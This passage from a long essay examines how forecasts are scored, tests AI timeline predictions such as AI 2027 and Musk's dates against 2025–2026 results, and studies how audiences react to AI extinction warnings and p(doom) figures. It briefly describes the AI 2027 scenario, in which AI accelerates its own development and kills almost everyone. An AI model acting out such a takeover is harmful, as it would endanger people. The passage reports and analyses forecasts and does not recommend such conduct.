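Denrell and Fang found support for their argument in two laboratory experiments and in professional forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*. A critic on the blog Daily Speculations complains that the newspaper data run only from mid-2002 to mid-2005 and that the measure of accuracy was odd. Three years is a short time to study rare events, so the argument depends mostly on the model and the experiments. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang worries that people will end up giving forecasting awards to "a procession of cranks". Aldous's simulated tournaments had a similar problem, but luck favored inaccurate forecasters there even over 100 questions, whereas the problem here comes from judging people on one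 question.

### When somebody keeps score

Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, held a forecasting tournament to find out how good political forecasts could get. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five teams and a control group gave probabilities on hundreds of questions, mostly about events between a month and a year away. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. IARPA graded the forecasts using Brier's original score. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament.

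The project's forecasters were volunteers, including engineers, lawyers, artists and students. Tetlock and Gardner call the best 2% or so *superforecasters*, and their publisher says this group was 60% more accurate than regular forecasters.

In a class that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock gave four reasons for the project's success. It found good forecasters, let them work together, trained them, and combined their answers with what he calls an "extremizing algorithm". The algorithm makes the combined forecast more confident, which is justified when people have separate evidence. The more diverse their viewpoints, the more confident it makes the forecast. So accurate forecasting did not always mean more caution.

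The tournament does not show how much difference scoring alone makes, because IARPA scored everybody and the winning team also selected and trained its members. Scoring certainly identified the people worth listening to, which nobody could have done from their job titles.

Some claims about superforecasters go too far, such as the claim that they beat intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* originally made a claim about "superforecasters" but later changed it to refer to the project's best method of combining forecasts, rather than to talented individuals. It also mentions another tournament, in which a rival team's relative Brier score was four times better than the official "top forecaster" team's. Skill at questions about the next year may not carry over to questions that take longer to resolve or are more unusual.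 Superforecasters have badly underestimated progress in AI, for example.

Good scores have not made forecasters famous. Tetlock and Gardner describe Bill Flack, a retired Department of Agriculture employee in Nebraska who answered about 300 of the tournament's questions and built an excellent record. CNN has never asked for his views, and nobody has invited him to speak on a panel at Davos.

Superforecasters have had more success as a group. Krueger reports in *getting it righter* that Tetlock and Mellers founded a company, Good Judgment Inc., in 2015, and that by March 2020 it was forecasting COVID-19 cases and deaths while President Trump was still comparing the virus to seasonal flu. The *Economist* later wrote that all eight of the superforecasters' predictions for 2023 were correct, and the *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that they had consistently beaten financial markets at predicting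 the Federal Reserve's next move. They have influence, but mostly among people who already follow forecasts closely.

Even organizations that rely on forecasts may not insist on accuracy. Gardner and Tetlock write that the economist Kenneth Arrow, as a young statistician in the Second World War, found that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless. When he warned the army, he was told that the commanding general knew this but needed them "for planning purposes". When Knowledge at Wharton asked Tetlock how the tournaments had affected the intelligence agencies that paid for them, he said that was still "to be determined", though he saw growing interest in scoring forecasts.

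## Public forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. That level is often *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any mental work as well as people can, though definitions vary among forecasters. Most of the forecast dates for AGI are still in the future, but enough shorter-range forecasts came due in 2025 and 2026 to test whether the boldest forecasters were the least accurate.

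### How a "most likely" year became a firm prediction

The best-known recent timeline comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, led the work. In the scenario, AI takes over programming at a leading company in early 2027 and speeds up its own development. By December, it is far better than any human at every mental task. In one of the two endings, AI kills almost everybody in 2030.

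The year 2027 was close to the authors' *modal* forecast, the single most likely year, but they did not think AGI would probably arrive then. Their *median*, the date by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, was later. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 22% in 2027, 18% in 2028 and 50% spread over later years. Their mode is 2027 and their median is the end of 2028, yet they think there is a 78% chance that AGI will not arrive in 2027. The median of such a forecast usually falls later than the mode because AGI could arrive decades later than expected but not decades sooner.

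According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when they started the first draft in early 2024. Lifland explained in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

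In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline, and that his team now expected AI to program by itself in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027". The article mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess. But like the *Guardian* and others, it compared that old mode with new figures based on medians, which makes any delay look longer. The table shows how much difference this makes for AGI, treating a year given without a month as the middle of that year.

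| What is compared | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mode with new median | 2027 | December 2030 | About 3½ years |
| Kokotajlo's medians | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years |
| Modes | About 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1 to 2 years |

Some reporters also attributed to Kokotajlo the dates on the project's website, which by default showed a forecast based on Lifland's assumptions. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. The newspapers correctly reported that both men had moved their dates back, but they exaggerated the change and made the original forecast sound much firmer than it was.

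The authors share the blame for this. Anyone who read only the title, AI 2027, saw a year and no probability, and Lifland says some readers were annoyed to find that 2027 wasn't the authors' median. The authors reply that they stressed their uncertainty several times in the text, and they have since added a paragraph about it to the foreword. They also wrote the second ending partly because they worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. Lifland accepts that the title drew more attention to the date than they expected, but thinks many readers moved in the right direction, towards believing AGI could come soon.

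The critics are right about the title. The authors admit that they did not report their old medians very prominently, and hedges inside a long document don't reach people who only hear its name. The authors chose to tell a story because stories reach a wide audience and feel more real than abstract arguments, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. But a detailed story can make an event seem more likely, as it did for Tetlock's experts when they imagined the break-up of Canada. Lifland recalls giving the specific goals the AI develops in the story only a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

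### When the dates moved back

The forecasts soon moved back toward earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. They define this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Their AGI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier. These changes reversed more than half of the delay that had made headlines in January.

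The main reason was faster progress on *time horizons*. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures an AI's time horizon by how long a human expert takes to do the software tasks that the AI can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo had thought time horizons were doubling about every five and a half months, and now thought they were doubling every four months.

The scenario was also detailed enough to score. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its numbers with events and concluded in February that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reported that it was 70 to 90% by October. The scenario covers 32 months from publication to superhuman AI in December 2027. At 70% of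 that pace, superhuman AI would arrive about 46 months after publication, in early 2029. At 90%, it would arrive in early 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect somewhat later dates because they think growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers will slow.

These grades depend on judgment calls, and the authors graded their own forecast. On METR's measure, for example, progress had run at 104% of the pace of one version of their forecast and 66% of another, because the graph they originally published contained an error. But they reported both figures and also listed misses, such as a forecast that AI would score 85% on a well-known programming test by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%.

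### Dates that move without a score

Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, has given many dates without probabilities. In 2022 he expected AGI by 2029, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, accused him of misleading the public. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year" and would exceed all humans combined in five years. A few weeks before the end of 2025, he thought AGI might come in 2026 (Gizmodo, 2025, *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026*). In July 2026 he again said five years, this time for AI to surpass human intelligence (Ingham, 2026, *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*). A month later he wrote that AI would be able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

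Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compares Musk's 2024 and August 2026 forecasts and argues that Musk simply pushed back the date. The forecasts set different tests, being smarter than any human and doing all digital work, but both predicted that AI would pass by the end of the following year. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, offered Musk a million-dollar bet both times and got no answer. The title of Marcus's *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* reflects an investor's proposal in 2024 to raise the stake. Without a bet, Musk had no money at stake when the first date passed, though his silence doesn't prove that he was bluffing.

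Marcus complains that most technology journalists pass on such claims without mentioning the speaker's record. The Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026), for instance, reported the August forecast without the earlier ones. Journalists can also make a forecast sound more certain than it was. Musk told an interviewer in 2024 that AI smarter than the smartest human was "probably next year, within two years". Tangermann's *Elon Musk Says That Within Two Years, AI Will Be Smarter* quotes this but leaves "probably" out of the headline.

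Because Kokotajlo published a median, newspapers could report that he had changed it. Musk never gives a median, so reporters have no such number to compare from one forecast to the next. A forecaster who saw how the press treated both men might conclude that it is safer not to publish probabilities.

### Making Anthropic's date checkable

In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In August 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark said that things were "pretty well on track", but that there were "many reasons this could not occur", according to *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*.

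In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt tried to make Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI testable. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he infers from Anthropic's description that powerful AI could do AI research with practically no human help, as well as most scientific and office work that people can do remotely. He argues that if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast was wrong. He also works out that, for the forecast to come true, AI would need to make research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September, and replace them almost entirely by December.

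Greenblatt couldn't tell what probability Anthropic had in mind. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, while words such as "could" suggest perhaps 25%. He assumed 50% and put his own estimate at 6%. With those numbers, Anthropic's Brier score on this question will be 0.25 whether or not powerful AI arrives in time (lower is better). Greenblatt's will be less than 0.01 if it doesn't arrive in time and 0.88 if it does.

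But a miss would be fairly weak evidence against Anthropic's judgment. It is 94% likely on Greenblatt's view and 50% likely on Anthropic's, so it should nearly double a listener's odds on Greenblatt's view over Anthropic's. A hit would be about eight times as likely on Anthropic's view as on Greenblatt's.

Greenblatt underestimated the pace of progress in one respect. His main argument was that Anthropic's date required progress far faster than the existing trend, which suggested that AI would complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Todd reports that AI reached that level in April, though this was still far from replacing research engineers.

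### Confident sceptics

People who expect AGI to take a long time can be overconfident too. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance by 2030 is claiming to be 95% sure that it won't arrive by then. Predicting that a dramatic event won't happen sounds modest and is correct for most such events, so speakers rarely lose credibility for it.

Marcus has expressed his doubts as firmly as Musk has expressed his hopes. Marcus (2025) wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that "pure scaling", which means building larger models with more data and computing power, had failed to produce AGI. He called *AI 2027* a "work of fiction". In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted the kind of progress that AI later made in mathematics, and Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy".

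Marcus was right that Musk's 2025 date would fail and wrong about Schmidt. His claim about scaling is harder to judge because it was true when he made it and included no date. Companies have also added other methods, such as training models by trial and error and letting them reason for longer, so later progress doesn't refute it. To his credit, Marcus has offered bets and listed ten tasks he thought AI would struggle with. In September 2026 he judged that AI had solved approximately none of them.

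### What happened

The people who get the most attention for bold forecasts did not do worst over the 18 months to October 2026, although they might be expected to if audiences reward overconfidence. Todd compared forecasts by several groups with what AI had achieved and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly, and what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

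Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well come by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to examine, so the ranking warrants a little caution. But many of the numbers are easy to check, and he judged his own forecasts harshly. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most people's forecasts, and AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had $100 billion by July. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would have little effect on employment and economic growth by then.

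Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a similar experience over a shorter period. The author made forecasts for the year in mid-January, and by early March the one about time horizons was already clearly too low.

The largest forecasting error concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Most earlier forecasts had put an AI-generated solution to one of them a decade or more away, but OpenAI announced one on September 8, 2026, for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. As many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it together, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

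| Forecasters | Forecast for AI solving such a problem |
|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | Median of about 2054 |
| 17 forecasters on the website Metaculus | Median of December 2035 |
| Median expert on a forecasting panel, 2025 | 60% by 2040, counting substantial help from AI |
| Todd | 7% by December 2027 |

The first and last rows come from Todd, the second from Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) and the third from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The questions differed. Metaculus, for instance, asked for a solution that AI found independently and a peer-reviewed journal published.

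Some of these forecasts were better than others. The panel's 60% forecast for 2040 left room for an early success, and its Brier score is a respectable 0.16 now that the answer is yes. A median of 2054 does worse. A researcher with that median who thought each year was equally likely to bring the solution, if it hadn't come already, would have given it only about a 4.5% chance of coming by the end of 2026. One such surprise may be bad luck, but over a thousand researchers answered this question, so their typical view was badly wrong.

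People who followed the evidence closely could make better short-term forecasts. In May 2026, one mathematician writing in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* called an AI proof in geometry a milestone and bet that progress would not soon plateau. The Navier–Stokes result came four months later.

### Why the bold forecasts held up

A forecast can give an early date without being confident. In early 2026 Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, which is startling but leaves about an 80% chance of a later date. Todd's 7% for mathematics sounds cautious, but it put a 93% probability on the wrong outcome.

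In a field that is changing quickly, predicting more of the same means predicting that the rapid change will continue. In Tetlock's study that rule beat most experts, partly because governments and borders usually stay as they are. In AI, it has meant predicting that test scores and revenues would keep climbing steeply, so forecasters who extended the trend sounded reckless. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up would last, and that he often chose a midpoint between the faster and slower trends, but the speed-up did last.

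Company leaders also see models before the public does, so listeners who took their confidence as a sign of knowledge may have been partly right. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that some company researchers they respect predict the early automation of AI research in private as well as in public. This suggests that the researchers are sincere, since Van Zant's advisers claimed more in public than in private when they were exaggerating to win clients. Sincere people can still be overconfident, however, and the researchers' sincerity is weak evidence about chief executives, whose companies need investors.

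### Why eighteen months cannot show who is calibrated

AI's scores on mathematics and programming tests and AI companies' revenue all depend on how fast AI improves in general. When one beats expectations, the others probably will too, so twenty forecasts about AI provide much less information than twenty independent ones.

Suppose that in early 2025 the faster trend had a 50% chance of lasting, and that the answer to each of twenty questions would be yes if it lasted and no if it didn't. A calibrated forecaster would have said 50% to every question, and an enthusiast might have said 90%. The trend lasted, so the enthusiast has a Brier score of 0.01, where lower is better, against the calibrated forecaster's 0.25, and appears to have won twenty times. But the enthusiast would have scored 0.81 if the trend had faded. The enthusiast's average across the two outcomes is 0.41, much worse than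 the 0.25 the calibrated forecaster would get either way.

Real questions are less closely tied together than that. If every pair among *n* results has a correlation of *r*, their average carries about as much information as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent results. For twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. Even with a correlation of 0.2, it is only about four.

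Some evidence from another period agrees with Todd. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, held a tournament on risks to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress but overestimated improvements in climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that superforecasters underestimated AI the most. Superforecasters made the same mistake again after 2025, when they had already seen the earlier results, so bad luck is a less convincing explanation.

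Assessments of forecasters' accuracy vary with the period and the forecasts chosen. In 2016, researchers asked 352 AI scientists when AI would reach 32 milestones. A writer checked their answers about six years later and concluded, in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, that the experts' view of progress had been "just right".

The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks the most prominent public predictions, had settled five of them by August 2026 and marked four as misses. The misses included Musk's date of 2025 and a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would soon write 90% of code. Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic can be consistent with this record, because the ledger marks whether a forecast came true on time, while Todd asks how late it was. A forecast that comes true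 a year after its deadline is a miss in the ledger but quite good by Todd's method. Both methods are reasonable, though a person planning around a deadline needs the ledger's.

The State of AI Report, written by investors, grades its own annual forecasts and reports 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses out of 69. Without probabilities, we can't tell from this record whether the forecasters were overconfident, because getting 48% right would be excellent for forecasts of unlikely events but poor for forecasts of near-certain ones.

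### Keeping score in public

Two projects have asked many people the same AI questions in advance, which avoids choosing forecasts with hindsight. In the first, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most worked in AI or had studied it, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the survey's median forecasts with the results.

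| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Programming (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

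A new OpenAI model raised the first two scores to 24% and 72% around the time of the survey, so those forecasts were less bold than they look. The group still did well on test scores. It predicted the 2025 FrontierMath result almost exactly, whereas Todd later forecast a lower score for the end of 2026. It greatly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later, so an early date didn't indicate poor judgment or special insight.

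The second project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey by the Forecasting Research Institute of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. It records how much people disagree, which a single date does not show. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30%. Wladawsky-Berger also notes that leaders of AI companies were predicting human-level AI for 2026 to 2029.

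LEAP also shows how quickly forecasts can go out of date. In the spring of 2026, its experts predicted how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

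The same survey gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Allowing for the other 20% moves the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving to roughly 2057. The institute explains the condition in its text, but its heading gives only the median date of 2050.

Publishing the questions and answers lets others catch such problems. According to the comments on its post *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its first LEAP report after critics found that it had misread a question in which panelists predicted other people's judgments. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment complains that a later summary left out nuance from the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in how people read those results.

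LEAP's organizers plan to identify the panel's most accurate forecasters, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. Those forecasters' records will be a better guide to next year's test scores than to the date of AGI. Epoch AI points out that Lifland and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, disagree mainly about how much test scores reveal about progress towards AGI. Both could forecast the scores perfectly for several years and still give very different dates.

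## Warnings of AI catastrophe and how audiences hear them

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years helping to train models at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and accused both companies of racing towards *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any human. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on *alignment* (getting AI to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

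Coxon's post soon had more than 110 million views. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) puts the count at 169 million by September 13. It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", though Amodei published a plan to keep building.

News outlets repeated Hubinger's figure for days, even though someone who puts the risk of extinction just above 10% may well think that humanity will probably survive. This suggests that audiences don't simply want certainty. The view count is weaker evidence than it looks, because it belongs to Coxon's post, which gave no probability. That post already had over 115 million views on the day Hubinger replied, so much of its audience probably saw it before hearing any number.

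### What "10%" means inside and outside a lab

*p(doom)* is an informal term for the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explains that inside an AI lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. Other people compare it with the risks they accept from a plane or a drug. Axios imagines Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

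Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that advanced AI will be a controllable tool, which would carry a 1% risk of killing everyone, and a 20% chance that it will be an agent with its own goals, which would carry a 50% risk. The overall estimate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%. Learning which theory is right would move the estimate to 1% or 50%. By contrast, an engineer who says that one rocket launch in ten fails has usually counted failures, and one more launch would hardly change the figure.

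Further research is more useful for one kind of 10% than the other, but both give a person the same chance of dying. The public is therefore right to treat the researcher's 10% as a serious hazard. If anything, the aircraft comparison is too mild, because people can't opt out of the risk from AI as they can from a flight.

People also use p(doom) to mean the probability of different events. The figures below come from Axios, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025).

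| Who | Probability | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | Extinction within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10% to 20% | Extinction |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Extinction, or permanent and severe loss of human power |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99% | Existential catastrophe |
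| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Effectively zero | Existential catastrophe |

Amodei looks more pessimistic than Hubinger here, but a disaster with survivors could count towards Amodei's figure and not Hubinger's. A reporter could honestly say that the surveyed researchers put the risk at 5% or at 16%, depending on which average the reporter uses. Hubinger's figure would also sound milder as an annual risk, since a steady chance of about 1% a year adds up to 10% over a decade.

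### Number, position, manner or timing

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists several earlier warnings, which give some idea of what made this one spread. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, his warning that "the world is in peril" drew about 1 million in two days.

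Giving a probability was neither necessary nor sufficient for a warning to get a strong reaction. Coxon's warning got one without a probability, and Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% had been public for years without a comparable response. Seniority doesn't explain the difference either, since Hinton is far better known.

Hubinger's position was more unusual because he still worked at the company he was describing. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stressed that he had spoken "on the record and unprompted". Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Giving up money in this way makes a claim more believable, as a bet does. But insiders had already spoken up in July 2026,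 when more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development.

Coxon wrote firmly that "these will soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything" (Fortune, 2026). Sharma was firm too, but got less than a hundredth as many views. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but in the line Lichtenberg quotes, Leike complains that safety had come second to "shiny products", which is much milder than saying that everyone could die. Coxon sounded sure about what his colleagues believed and how the companies behaved, but said only that AI "could" kill people. This is close to what Galef recommends, which is to make a modest claim about the outcome in an assured manner.

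Lichtenberg thinks the timing mattered most. Americans had turned against data centers in early 2026, and by September 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing. Coxon's audience was already angry with the industry, while Hinton's audience in 2023 was still marveling at ChatGPT.

Chance may also have contributed, through what economists call an *information cascade*. Suppose users can see whether earlier users shared a post, and trust everyone's judgment as much as their own. If the first two share it because they find it convincing, a third who doubts it may decide that two opinions outweigh one and share it anyway. Every later user will reason the same way, so even millions of shares would contain no more information than the first two. A false warning can spread this way as easily as a true one, so Coxon's reach is not evidence that he was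 right.

One case is not enough to separate these explanations. Coxon was an insider, wrote plainly, gave up money, had a senior colleague's support, and posted when the public was already hostile and AI had improved enormously. Removing any one of these factors might have made little difference, or might have left him with the million views that Sharma got.

### Opinion polls before and after

Many people already feared extinction from AI before Coxon resigned. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). About 93% of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters polled, did not list AI. So believing that extinction is likely is not enough to make AI a priority for most people.

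In a later poll, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

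The 27% and 73% figures do not measure a change in fear, because the polls asked different questions and "concerned" is ambiguous. A person who thinks extinction has a 1% chance can truthfully say they are very concerned, because the outcome would be so bad. Quinnipiac did repeat one question from March, on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share expecting more harm had changed little, at 53%, but people could become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer to that question.

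Political allegiance seems to affect how people respond to warnings. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The latest figures, from three years later, are 61% and 44%. Both groups could hear the same scientists in that time, so the warnings alone don't explain why only liberals became more worried.

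Quinnipiac also found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Distrust of a company makes people doubt its promises, but it may not make them doubt its alarming claims as much. Someone who doubts a car maker's praise of its brakes will probably still listen when its chief engineer says they might fail.

People wanted precautions even without being certain of disaster. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

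### Experiments with dates

A vivid warning often includes an early date. In March 2024, political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of dates on 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to threaten jobs in many occupations, from software engineering to nursing. Each group saw a different date for this, either 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group saw no date.

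The earlier forecast dates generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs, according to the abstract of *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025). They also did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, they found that reading a forecast increased concern about unemployment but did not change policy preferences.

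UC Merced's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), is inconsistent about this. It first says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which conflicts with the abstract. It later says that only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry. That can be true even if 2060 was not the most worrying date, because one group's result can just reach statistical significance while another's just misses it.

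The researchers suggest that people may have found the 2060 forecast more credible than the 2026 one. If so, naming an early date may make a warning less credible, which could offset the urgency it adds. But the study did not test how credible people found the forecasts.

Each group would have had about 610 people if the groups were equal. A comparison of two groups that size can reliably detect a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations but could miss a smaller one. The policy finding does agree with three earlier experiments by Zhang, in which warnings about automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2019). All this research was about jobs, however, and people may respond differently to a warning that their lives are at risk.

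### Experiments with arguments and messages

Two contributors to AI Impacts, a research group, ran four informal polls to test arguments about extinction from AI. About 570 people took part, 500 of them in the largest poll. They estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or severely disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated again.

The arguments left most people's estimates unchanged. In the largest poll, 65% kept the same estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. If people who changed their estimates were equally likely to raise or lower them, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in fifteen. The average estimate rose by 1.3 percentage points. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, which suggests that asking people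 how convincing they find a message is a poor way to test it.

The argument from expert opinion did worst, lowering people's estimates on average. It cited an expert estimate of around 5%, while the median estimate across the polls was 11%. Many readers were learning that experts were less worried than they were, so they had good reason to lower their estimates. An argument that quoted Hinton's 10% to 20% might have raised people's estimates instead. There were also only about 45 people per argument, so the ranking could easily change in a repeat.

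In an early version, the researchers printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, slightly more people raised their estimates than lowered them. A warning that includes counterarguments may therefore persuade fewer people, although the early version had only 40 participants.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared messages about existential risk with messages about jobs, children, inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The study surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025, using three messages on each theme. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the 18 messages at random and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall,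 but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why extinction warnings are weak: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to a danger unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers expect a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" to attract attention and then be dismissed. The test didn't cover any of these explanations.

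The study also measured only relative appeal, so the message that came last could still persuade many people. Each theme had three messages, so one badly worded message could drag down the average. A line about an AI therapist did so poorly that the mental health theme would have scored neutral without it. The researchers work for groups that campaign or advise on policy, and they wanted to know what would make people sign petitions or contact representatives. A speaker who wants people to hold accurate beliefs about extinction has a different goal, and can't meet it by talking about jobs instead.

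### A firm speaker at Harvard

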